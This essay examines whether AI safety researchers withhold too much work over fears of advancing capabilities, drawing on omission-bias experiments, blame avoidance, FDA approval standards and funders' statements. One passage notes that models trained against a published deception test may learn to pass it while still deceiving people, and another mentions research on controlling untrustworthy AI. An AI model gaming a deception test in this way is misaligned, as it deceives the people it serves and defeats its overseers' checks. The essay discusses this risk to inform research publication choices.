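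Experimental AI research still seemed harder to reproduce in the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and the research questions from two unpublished papers. One of the papers, by researchers including staff at the UK AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The agents handled the engineering and proposed hypotheses much like the original authors' first ideas, but rejected those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

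AI companies have released stronger models since then, so the agents' poor judgment may not protect secrets for long. Even in this study, the agents found the starting ideas without help, and a company with skilled engineers could test those ideas itself. If the danger lies in a hypothesis, secrecy may not delay others for long. Secrecy probably works for longer when the valuable part is months of careful experiments.

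A company's lead is another rough measure of how long its secret methods stay useful. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap looked larger in mathematics, where First Proof's reviewers rated the open-weight system they tested below the leading model from ten months earlier. Computing power also contributes to these gaps, so they don't measure only how long others take to rediscover the methods.

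### What a delay is worth

A delay in capabilities helps most if safety researchers can use the extra time. If they need more capable models to make progress, the delay also slows their work, and *C* is lower than it seems. 307th thinks good alignment research needs contact with powerful systems.

A 2026 study tested how often that had been true. It covered 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. A language model judged how much each one's main result depended on frontier models, the most capable models at the time, and could score 477 of the 521.

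| What the main result needed | All 477 | 96 most cited |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Models behind the frontier were enough, but stronger ones improved the work | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

None of the 43 theoretical papers needed frontier models or benefited much from them, and the same was true of 86.5% of the interpretability papers. Among the subfields, research on evaluating models benefited most often. Research on monitoring and controlling untrustworthy AI had the highest share of papers that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%, presumably because a weak model isn't a realistic adversary.

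The scores are approximate. When the author scored ten papers by hand, five of the scores matched the language model's and the other five were one level off. None of the disagreements involved papers that needed a frontier model, and that category stayed small when the author changed the instructions to favor it. The study leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, which probably depends on frontier models more often.

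These results suggest that most safety researchers could make good use of a delay. Even the 13 papers that needed a frontier model could have been written during a delay, because existing models would still be available. But a delay would postpone research on future models, and the study could not count papers that were impossible to write. If the decisive alignment problems appear only in future models, today's researchers could spend a long delay on the wrong problems.

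### Publishing by degrees

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended starting with a small circle when a result could greatly advance capabilities, and publishing widely when it couldn't. Researchers can send a private draft to a few trusted people, post on a forum such as LessWrong, release a public preprint, or submit to a conference. Each option reaches more people than the one before, but a smaller share of them care about alignment.

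They considered basic insights into how neural networks work the most dangerous, because these could lead to new designs or training methods. They thought methods for detecting what a model represents were safer, and further evidence for a known finding safer still. They advised researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior, and told unsupervised beginners not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

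If most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers who work on similar topics, sharing a draft privately with them keeps much of the benefit and avoids most of the spillover. But private drafts do little for newcomers, and researchers can't fully control how many people see their work. Some of Nanda's work spread widely among academics after his description of it went viral on Twitter.

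Publishing a detection method can also be risky for a reason unrelated to capabilities. If a company trains its models against a published test for deception, the models may learn to pass that test while still deceiving people in ways it does not cover. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore thought researchers should keep some tests in reserve.

The people consulted disagreed widely. One thought it clearly good to publish almost all interpretability research, and suspected that objections came more from a moral rule against doing harm than from estimates of the consequences. Another expected that understanding models well enough to detect deception would also make large capability gains possible, and wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that methods for making a network easier to interpret often make it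 perform worse, and thought it might be especially important to publish them.

Casper and Nanda doubted that people should do much research that is too dangerous to publish. Nanda thought researchers would usually do better to choose a project with a clearer benefit for alignment, and he cared more about which projects the field values than about who gets to read the results. This conflicts with Byrnes's practice of developing ideas privately until others find them.

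Soares wanted a large interpretability community whose members would share everything, but only with one another, and would promise not to use the results to advance capabilities. He said this would take "magic coordination powers". In the comments, a supporter of secrecy suggested a website where authors could choose who sees their work, perhaps with legal agreements against using it for capabilities, but could not picture it working. Until something better existed, the commenter advised keeping sensitive results within a single research group.

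## Omission bias

A team could get every number in Christiano's formula right and still withhold too much if it treats harm it causes by publishing as worse than equal harm it fails to prevent. 307th suggested that this kind of bias is one source of caution among people worried about AI. Psychologists have studied omission bias since about 1990, mostly with invented stories about vaccines, medical treatments and people who behave badly.

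### The vaccination experiment

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published the best-known experiment in 1990 and summarized it in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994). Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

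A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9. These reluctant participants would tolerate about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all. Someone who stops at 5 counts a death from the vaccine twice as heavily as a death from the flu.

*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2000) reports that participants became more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that some children belonged to a group at risk of dying from the vaccine. This information should have made no difference, because the overall risk was unchanged and no test could show whether a particular child was in the group. Alignment researchers are in a similar position if they believe that one paper in a hundred is very dangerous but can't tell which one. Each paper may then feel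 riskier than the average risk justifies.

### Judging acts and omissions

The vaccination experiment asked people what they would do themselves, whereas *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) began with how people judge others. In one story, a tennis player named John is about to face a much better player, Ivan, and knows that the house salad dressing contains an ingredient that will make Ivan ill. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a similar story about a witness who either lies to the police or stays silent, 68% rated the silence as less immoral.

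Participants might have assumed that a silent John was less determined to do harm. In a follow-up with 36 people, John is just about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it. Of the 36, 33 agreed that John's intentions were the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation worse, and nobody judged the silence worse. Ten of 33 is a much smaller share than 65%, though the follow-up also differed in other ways, such as leaving out how the story ended.

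Spranca and colleagues then gave 48 participants a medical decision. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that danger but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Participants rated each option from −100 to 100, and later rated the same options with the two risks swapped. These are the average ratings when they imagined being the patient's doctor:

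| | Treat | Do nothing | Lead of the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment is safer (15% against 20%) | 53 | −38 | 91 points |
| Doing nothing is safer (15% against 20%) | −52 | 63 | 114 points |

On average, the bias weakened people's preference for the safer treatment but did not reverse it. Across versions of the decision for a doctor, a patient and a public health official, participants preferred the riskier omission in 13% of comparisons and the riskier treatment in 2%.

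A minority like this can still matter if its members can block a decision. Suppose any of a paper's five coauthors can veto publication, and each independently has a 13% chance of preferring the more harmful omission. The chance that at least one of them does is about 50%. This is the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, because when every member of a team has a veto, the most cautious one decides.

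### Causation, responsibility and regret

Many participants thought John had not really caused Ivan's illness by staying silent. Of the 26 who judged silence less harshly and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said John played a larger causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this explained their ratings. In later experiments, people excused a harmful omission partly because the harm had another cause, or because it would have happened even if the person had been absent or unaware of it.

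If an AI system causes a disaster, the company that built it will be the obvious cause, and hardly anyone will think of a researcher who kept a useful safety method private. But the company is also an obvious cause if it builds something dangerous using a method that another researcher published. Under this explanation, both researchers have an excuse, so the predicted difference between them is smaller than the difference between John's two choices.

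Felt responsibility is a second proposed cause. One participant in the medical experiment acknowledged that the treatment was slightly safer, but said they would be to blame if it caused brain damage. In *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, apparently because they expected to feel more culpable for any side effects. Omissions can also help people escape punishment by others, which gives even someone who feels no guilt a reason to prefer them.

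People may also choose the option they expect to regret less. In one of Baron and Ritov's experiments, 62 students compared two investors who had each made 6,000 shekels and missed the chance to make 10,000. One had switched shares and the other had not. About two thirds of the students thought the one who had switched would feel worse.

Expected regret depends on what people will find out afterward. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) found that participants tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the decision maker would learn the outcome. Researchers usually expect to see at least some of how others use a paper they publish, so they can easily imagine regretting publication.

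### How well the effect holds up

Spranca and colleagues had shown each participant all the endings side by side, and critics suspected that this design caused the effect. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 American adults, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Participants still judged the acts more harshly, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 62% of the time, a random person who read about an act would give a harsher rating than a random person who read about an omission.

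The evidence for the proposed causes of the bias was weaker. Participants saw the acts as more causal than the omissions, but only by 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations. They also saw the acts as more intentional, so some of the harsher ratings may have been reasonable inferences about motive. They expected slightly more regret after the omissions, whereas the regret explanation predicts more after the acts. Jamison and colleagues suggested that participants may have imagined John regretting that he had not done more to win. The medical experiments are a closer match for alignment researchers' situation, because these researchers do not set out to hurt anyone.

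Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in a meta-analysis whose methods they had registered in advance. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anything from small to fairly large. Some tests suggested that journals had been more likely to publish positive results, though the effect survived most corrections for this. Yeung and colleagues had presented an earlier version of the analysis on a poster, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*. There they put the average at 0.80 and attributed 94% of the variation among results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average is therefore a poor guide to any particular setting.

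The effects were stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, but 307th's hypothesis is about what researchers decide. A researcher could think that someone who released a dangerous paper had behaved worse than someone who withheld a valuable one, and still make sensible decisions about their own work. Evidence that people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions is therefore at most indirect evidence that researchers withhold too much.

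The evidence on decisions is also disputed. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. A clear majority in both groups said they would. Further experiments suggested that the measures in earlier studies had made people look more opposed to vaccination than they were. Few participants mentioned action or inaction as a reason for their choice. Their choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

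A survey of parents' real decisions provides more evidence of omission bias. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) received survey responses from 103 subscribers to a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Those who did not vaccinate their children were more likely to show the bias, even among people with similar beliefs about the vaccine's dangers. But the magazine's readers were probably unusually interested in the controversy, and parents who had already refused the vaccine may have adopted a principle that justified their choice.

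Safety researchers and funders make decisions that affect many other people, and it is unclear whether this strengthens or weakens omission bias. Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* describes a study of 2,400 people in which the hypothetical flu had a 10% chance of killing and the vaccine a 5% chance. Participants who imagined deciding as a parent, doctor or medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. In Spranca and colleagues' medical experiment, the bias was largest for the public health official, at 23 points against 14 for the patient, but the difference was not statistically significant.

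Alignment research is more like a vaccine than a treatment, since it is meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened. Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in medical decision-making*, asked 748 people how likely they would be to take various medicines, varying the number of reported side effects and the number of people who had taken each medicine. At comparable levels of risk, the number of side effects influenced people more for vaccines than for other medicines. This suggests that people may be especially sensitive to visible harms from a preventive measure, although the study did not test omission bias.

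Some experiments even find a preference for acting. Ashby, Rakow and Yechiam (2017), in *'Tis better to choose and lose than to never choose at all*, note that many people enter competitions even when entering loses them money on average, and find a similar preference for risky choices without competition.

If alignment researchers resemble the participants in these studies, omission bias probably affects close decisions most. When the possible benefit and harm are equally large, a researcher who gives the harm from publishing double weight would withhold a result with a 60% chance of being helpful but publish one with a 90% chance. Omission bias alone would therefore not explain a widespread refusal to publish clearly helpful work.

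### Which option counts as the omission

No known experiment has tested omission bias in alignment researchers. The laboratory results are hard to apply to them because it isn't always obvious which of their options is the omission.

Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) argue in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* that people react more strongly to bad outcomes when the behavior that led to them was unusual. Doing nothing is often normal, but just after a loss, for example, people expect a change of plan, and the usual tendency to regret action more than inaction weakens or even reverses. Past habits, the expectations of a job and other people's behavior can all affect what seems normal.

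In most of science, publishing a finished result is normal. Coauthors expect a paper, employers count it, and an author who withholds it has to explain why. Withholding is therefore the unusual choice, and an author can be expected to regret it more if it turns out badly. But publishing still looks like an act in other ways. Somebody has to write and submit the paper, and the harm from a spillover would not have happened in the same way if the author had never existed. It is therefore unclear which choice omission bias favors for a finished paper at an ordinary university. At MIRI, where staff needed a reason to release each result, withholding was normal and required no action, so the bias should have favored secrecy.

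The prediction is clearer for a project that nobody has started. Researchers drop most of their ideas, so dropping one more is normal and requires no action. Any disaster that the project might have prevented would also have happened without the researcher. But once the project is underway, stopping it requires action, such as reassigning staff and perhaps returning a grant. The same bias could therefore make a team too reluctant both to start risky work and to stop it.

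Most people would probably see declining a grant application as an omission, even though somebody has to send the rejection. The applicant ends up where they would have been if the funder did not exist, and rejecting applications is an ordinary part of a funder's job. Ending support for an existing grantee is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the similar example of a donor who calls an attorney to cancel a regular payment that was keeping a starving child alive. Some philosophers think the donor merely allows the child to die, even though making the call is an action, but others disagree.

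Omission bias is also different from a preference for keeping things as they are. In a 1992 study that Baron and Ritov describe, people who had to act to keep the current situation tended to let it change. A lab could use this difference to test its staff. It could randomly assign some finished drafts to a rule that releases them after six months unless someone objects, and the rest to a rule that holds them until someone approves. If researchers judge each draft only on its merits, both rules should release about the same share. A large difference would show that the default matters, but not which rule releases the right amount.

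### Whether the asymmetry is a mistake

Spranca and colleagues classified the preference for harmful omissions over harmful acts as a bias because their stories held intentions, knowledge and consequences constant. They relied on philosophers who think an act can be worse than an omission only if one of these differs, but many moral philosophers disagree.

In 1975, James Rachels made a well-known argument that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones intends to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and does not save him. Rachels thought that Smith behaves no worse than Jones.

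Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is mainly about what can justify an action. In his view, overriding a person's right not to be harmed requires stronger reasons than overriding a right to be helped. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally bad even if the distinction matters in other cases. Quinn's point applies more directly to publishing, because an author who releases risky work usually has a justification, the expected benefit to safety. On his view, that benefit may have to be considerably larger than the expected harm.

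Frances Kamm offers a simpler test case, in which a runaway trolley is heading toward five people and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn it. If she is right, doing harm is worse than allowing it, at least when the consequences are equal, and a researcher who expects equal harm from publishing and withholding should withhold.

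The medical maxim "first, do no harm" leads to similar advice. Read literally, it would also forbid surgery and most drugs, so doctors can only follow it as a warning against treatments whose risks outweigh their benefits. Doctors can also ask a patient to accept the risks of a treatment, but a researcher can't ask everyone a more powerful AI might affect.

Consequentialists, who judge choices by their results, reply that people who die because a safety method never appeared lose just as much as people who die because of a spillover. This reply is stronger when both choices endanger the same people. In one version of Ritov and Baron's vaccination experiment, participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the children the vaccine would kill would otherwise have died of the flu. A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI could kill almost anyone, so a helpful paper mostly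 replaces a larger risk to each person with a smaller one, whereas the bystander who turns the trolley sacrifices one group to save another.

It is also debatable whether publishing a paper that someone else misuses amounts to doing harm, since the author supplies an idea but a company chooses to build the dangerous system. Authors sometimes add that another team would soon have published the same idea. That reduces the difference their decision makes, but it doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it. In an example from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death has still killed the prisoner, even though a colleague would have done it in his place.

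Withholding alignment research may be worse than an ordinary failure to help. Parents who do not feed their children do something seriously wrong, even though they only allow harm, because they are responsible for feeding them. Similarly, a researcher who has accepted money to make AI safer arguably has a stronger duty to share a useful method than a stranger who happens to think of it.

Giving extra weight to the harm one does also causes trouble when the effects are hard to foresee. Almost any paper will have distant good and bad consequences that nobody can predict. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm. If so, the unforeseeable harms count for more than the unforeseeable benefits instead of cancelling out, and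 nearly every publication looks wrong, along with nearly everything else people do. A defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm can avoid this by giving extra weight only to foreseeable harm, but the spillovers that worried Soares at MIRI were largely unforeseeable.

A researcher who on principle gives double weight to harm from publishing will make the same decisions as one who does so out of bias, so no one could distinguish them by what they published. Even Spranca and colleagues accepted that people might make better moral judgments overall by respecting the distinction between acts and omissions than by trying to calculate consequences each time, although they thought this unlikely.

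### Applying the reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect an irrational preference for the way things are. Their evidence included a survey that asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% preferred to keep their service and 5.7% chose the second group's. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep theirs and 5.8% chose the first group's.

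The reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down. People who think an increase would be bad should consider whether a decrease would be good. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the current level happens to be about right. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to people who object to raising human intelligence but would not want to lower it either.

Suppose a lab publishes 60% of its alignment results, and its staff oppose raising this to 80%. Someone applying the reversal test would ask them whether 40% would be better. If they reject that too, they have to defend 60%. They may struggle if the figure comes from a years-old rule meant for different research. But if the lab reviewed each result and published those that seemed helpful on balance, they can reasonably answer that publishing more would add results that seemed harmful and publishing less would remove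 helpful ones. As LessWrong's *Reversal test* notes, the test only shifts the burden of proof, and people can often meet it.

A team that does not want to release a finished paper can test its reluctance by imagining that the paper came out by accident last month, and that the team could make everyone forget it without effort or side effects. If the team would rather leave the paper in circulation, it seems to think the world is better off with it, so its reluctance to publish needs an explanation other than the paper's expected harm.

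Someone who refuses to publish the paper but would also refuse to erase it after an accidental release need not be biased. They may believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and leaving the release alone only allows whatever harm follows. A team that would erase the paper is also consistent, but it may still be wrong about the danger. If it gives the paper a 40% chance of being helpful when the true figure is 80%, it will pass the test and withhold good work. The test also misses the opposite mistake, since an author who wants the credit and underestimates the harm will publish the paper and would not erase it.

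## Blame avoidance among researchers and funders

Blame avoidance is choosing the option that draws the least blame, even when another option has better expected results. It differs from omission bias, which treats harm from acting as worse than harm from not acting. A researcher can weigh both kinds of harm equally, conclude that publishing a result would probably do more good than harm, and still withhold it because nobody will criticize them for withholding it.

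Omission bias and fear of blame lead to different choices when nobody can identify the author. A researcher with omission bias would still feel responsible if an anonymous paper did harm, while one who fears only blame would have little reason to withhold it. So a team that won't publish a paper under its own name but would be glad to see it appear anonymously is probably worried about blame, especially since it would get no credit for the anonymous paper.

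### From a bad outcome to blame

People are blamed for a decision only when somebody notices a bad outcome, traces it to them, and judges that they behaved badly. The prospect of blame affects their decision only if they anticipate it.

Suppose a research team has a result with a 60% chance of being helpful on balance and a 40% chance of being harmful. If the team publishes it and it turns out to be harmful, there might be a 50% chance that anyone notices the harm, and then a 50% chance that they trace it to the team. The overall risk of blame from publishing is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If the team withholds a helpful result, there might be a 5% chance that anyone notices the loss, and then a 20% chance that they trace it to the team. The overall risk of blame from withholding is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.6%. Publishing is the better choice if the possible benefit and harm are equal, but it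 is about 17 times as likely to bring blame.

These figures are invented, and the gap is probably smaller inside an organization, where coauthors who lose a publication know who blocked it. Publishing also brings credit and sometimes a promotion, which may matter more to an author than a 10% chance of criticism.

Alignment researchers have seen people blamed for spillovers. Two years after Christiano stopped working on RLHF at OpenAI, critics were still debating how responsible he was for ChatGPT's effect. MIRI has had to answer questions about what its funding produced, but the questions concerned its output as a whole, because outsiders can't name a particular result it should have published.

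### The taking game

Psychologists have tested whether the threat of punishment makes people prefer omissions to actions. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Would Rather Let Bad Things Happen Than Cause Them* describes an experiment by Peter DeScioli, John Christner and Robert Kurzban in which one player, the owner, started with a dollar. Another player, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the timer run out, they got 85 cents, the owner got nothing, and the other 15 cents disappeared. In some games, a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker at no cost to themselves.

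| | Take 10 cents | Take 90 cents | Let the timer run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps | 90 cents | 10 cents | Nothing |
| Takers who chose this without a punisher | 8% | 64% | 28% |
| Takers who chose this with a punisher | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| Average deduction by punishers | 2.8 cents | 20.8 cents | 14.4 cents |

Letting the timer run out was worse for both players than taking 90 cents, yet it became the most common choice when a third player could punish. Punishers also rated this omission as less wrong than taking the 90 cents (4.3 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale). After the average deduction, takers kept slightly more by letting the timer run out (70.6 cents) than by taking the 90 cents (69.2 cents).

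The result held in a second experiment that let takers split the dollar evenly. The share who let the timer run out rose from 21% to 49% when they faced a punisher. In follow-up games, takers could reach the 85-cent outcome only by choosing it. Few did, with or without a punisher, and punishers deducted more for it than for taking 90 cents. Punishers had been lenient in the earlier experiments because the taker did nothing, not because they misunderstood the outcome.

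DeScioli and his colleagues concluded that people strategically choose omissions to avoid condemnation. But the players' forecasts don't entirely fit the idea that they were trying to keep the most money. When asked after the first experiment what most punishers would do, players on average predicted a deduction of 23 cents for taking 90 cents and 21 cents for letting the timer run out. By that forecast, a taker would have ended up with 64 cents by letting the timer run out and 67 cents by taking the 90 cents. Some takers may have cared about disapproval itself, or may have expected more leniency than the average player did.

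The owners, who lost the money, did not rate the omission as significantly less wrong than the theft. Victims may care mainly about how much they lost. But the owner in the game knew what had happened to the dollar, whereas someone hurt by an AI system would probably never learn that an unpublished paper could have prevented the harm.

Jonathan Baron, whose experiments had treated the preference for omissions as a bias, objected in *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011). He pointed out that a player might let the timer run out because of confusion or indecision, so punishers could reasonably see it as less intentional. Spranca and colleagues had taken care to make intentions equal, but this experiment included no such check. Baron also noted that people show omission bias about vaccines even though others are more likely to punish a failure to vaccinate. Even if takers were only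 responding to the punishers, the punishers' leniency toward omissions would need an explanation. Baron thought that explanation had to involve a bias somewhere.

Baron's objections are a good reason to doubt that fear of punishment explains omission bias in general, but they are weaker against the idea that researchers withhold work to avoid blame. Outsiders can't tell whether a team withheld a paper deliberately, abandoned it or never got around to writing it, and that ambiguity protects the team from blame just as a missed deadline protected the takers. If critics judge omissions leniently, a researcher benefits whether or not they have good reasons for doing so.

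A larger difference between the game and research is that the takers were enriching themselves at someone else's expense, while an alignment researcher usually has to choose between two options that could each harm the public. The experiment shows that the threat of punishment can push people toward an omission that is worse for everyone, but it can't show how often this happens among people trying to do good.

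### When people do punish omissions

A 2021 study tested whether people punish acts more than omissions just because doing so usually requires punishing fewer people. Usually only one person drops a piece of litter on a beach, but dozens could have picked it up, so enforcing a rule against littering takes fewer punishments than enforcing a rule that everyone must clean up. If people care about keeping the number of punishments low, they should punish omissions more when fewer people fail to act than act.

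The study had 580 participants across four experiments. In the main one, groups of five played repeated rounds for money. A player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could then undo the damage by pressing green buttons, at a total cost of 40. If neither did, an uninvolved bystander could propose fines for everyone responsible, and the victim accepted or rejected the proposal. For every three units of fines, the bystander and victim together paid one. In another version, the harm occurred only if two players pressed red and a third did not press green.

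In that second version, the cheaper policy was to fine the one player who had refused to help, but 32 of 37 groups still proposed larger fines on average for the players who had pressed red. In the version with one actor and two omitters, 27 of 35 groups did. Efficiency made some difference, but less than whether a player had acted or refused to help.

Yet people punished omissions far more often than the researchers had expected. Of the 179 participants who could propose fines for both actions and omissions, 86 proposed one for an omitter at least once. Everyone in the game could see who had failed to press the green button, and rescuing the victim was clearly that player's role. In separate experiments, DeScioli and other colleagues found that people condemned an omission more when it left physical evidence than when someone just failed to act in time. People may therefore usually be lenient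 toward omissions partly because they aren't sure whether the person chose to do nothing, and withholding research usually creates a lot of that uncertainty.

Punishment also varied with participants' views of what was fair. About half of the participants in the main experiment thought it was fairer to punish the harmful act than the omission, and 30% thought punishing either was equally fair. People with the most lopsided view spent an estimated 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, compared with 0.6 units for those who considered both equally fair to punish. The survey came after the game, so participants may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had done. But if opinions do affect punishment, researchers have less to gain from withholding in a community that considers harmful acts and omissions equally serious.

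### Drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar choice between two errors. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that does not work and may have dangerous side effects, or reject one that would have saved lives. People often argue that officials have more to fear from the first error. Doctors can identify patients injured by an approved drug, but they usually can't tell which patients a rejected drug would have saved. If officials respond to this difference, approval standards are likely to be too strict.

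Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tested how strict the FDA's drug approval standards are. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that has no effect, and trial designers typically recruit enough patients to have about an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. These numbers are the same whether the disease is mild or almost always fatal.

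Their alternative is Bayesian decision analysis. It assigns a level of harm to each error, using US data on how much death and disability each disease causes, and assigns a prior probability that the drug works. It then finds the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm to patients, including those who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. In an earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) also reported results for two serious diseases other than cancer.

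| Disease | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Usual 2.5% standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% | Much too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | Much too strict |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% | Too strict |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% | Too lax |

For a patient with advanced pancreatic cancer, trying a useless drug does little harm compared with missing one that works. Prostate cancer is less deadly on average, so the side effects of a useless drug matter more.

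Fear of blame should make regulators too strict about drugs for both pancreatic and prostate cancer, but the figures fit that prediction only for pancreatic cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo attribute the usual standard to a convention that trial designers borrowed from other industries, especially manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than rejecting a good drug. Blame may still help to keep the convention in place. If something goes wrong, an official who applied the usual standard has an easy defense, while one who chose 25% for a particular disease has to defend that choice personally. This is only a possible explanation, because the study measured how strict the standards were, not whom the public blamed.

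Critics also attack the FDA for being too slow, and the agency has created four programs to speed up treatments for serious conditions. Patients with a fatal disease know they are waiting for a drug, and they can organize and complain. No one knows they are waiting for a withheld alignment result, so researchers probably face less pressure to release their work than regulators face to approve drugs.

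Alignment groups could borrow a technique from Montazerhodjat and Lo, who also calculate how harmful each kind of error would have to be to justify a given threshold. A lab that publishes only when it is at least 90% confident that a result is helpful is acting as if a harmful release would do nine times as much damage as a helpful one would do good. If its staff consider the two about equal, they should explain why they need 90%. They may have a good reason, but they may also be protecting themselves. A single threshold for all results will probably be too strict for some and too lax for others, as the FDA's standard seems to be.

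### What funders have said

Some funders discuss spillovers openly. In 2023 a potential donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would have sent it $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that AI safety funding was advancing capabilities. One of the fund's managers replied that they could not promise that donating would do more good than harm, and doubted that any project aimed at the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of being beneficial overall.

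The manager thought the fund avoided spillovers better than most large funders, but not as well as a sensible donor who cared about nothing else, because the fund was also trying to do as much good as possible. It had not kept good track of grants that turned out to be harmful, though it was working on this. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid blame would be unlikely to write this answer. But the exchange also shows that a fund can lose a donation of several hundred thousand dollars over a reputation for spillovers, while it would rarely lose one that large for rejecting a single unknown applicant.

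The same manager said that, for legal or public relations reasons, the fund could not make a small number of grants they had liked. Someone at the fund tried to find other funders for the most promising of these. The manager did not say whether any were for alignment research.

Oliver Habryka similarly argued in a podcast that the public relations interests of Open Philanthropy's main funder, Good Ventures, had stifled it (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*). The clearest example concerns politics. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. A critic replied that staff would judge projects least accurately where Good Ventures had strong reputation-related opinions, because they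 had to stay in agreement with it. lukeprog answered that his team recommended such projects to other funders and that good proposals were scarcer than money. None of this was about technical research, which is less likely to embarrass a funder politically.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research proposals set a higher bar for 3 of its 21 topics. This may have had nothing to do with spillovers into capabilities, because according to the announcement, the list favored areas the evaluators knew well. Caution about spillovers could explain the higher bar for one topic, the design of language models that are easier to understand, since a new kind of model could easily be useful for capabilities. The danger is less obvious for the other two, which were conceptual work on the risks of AI and new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

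Funders sometimes admit they were too careful. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund describes following up on one case and becoming reasonably sure that none of the feared problems had occurred. The manager calls it a good example of how an abundance of caution can do more harm than good. The same post mentions donors who quickly funded projects because they assumed the fund would support them, when it had already rejected several of those projects. Keeping rejections private protects applicants but also prevents others from learning the fund's judgment.

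There is no direct public evidence that a funder has declined good alignment research for fear of blame. This absence is only weak evidence that funders don't do this, because a funder that did would have little reason to say so.

The effect of staff shortages is much better documented. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (previously Open Philanthropy) wrote in 2026 that proposals that seemed good enough were regularly rejected or delayed, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, describes the same problem. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI grants that year, and each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. For each grantmaker it didn't hire, that money usually sat in an account for another year.

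A commenter on the post found this hard to believe and named five well-known organizations that could make good use of another $10 million. Someone at Coefficient Giving declined to discuss particular groups, but gave general reasons why even a good organization can be short of money. For example, it may want a wider range of donors, or staff may not have had time to review its latest needs. So funders do face criticism for grants they fail to make, at least to well-known organizations, but an unknown researcher with a risky idea has no such defenders.

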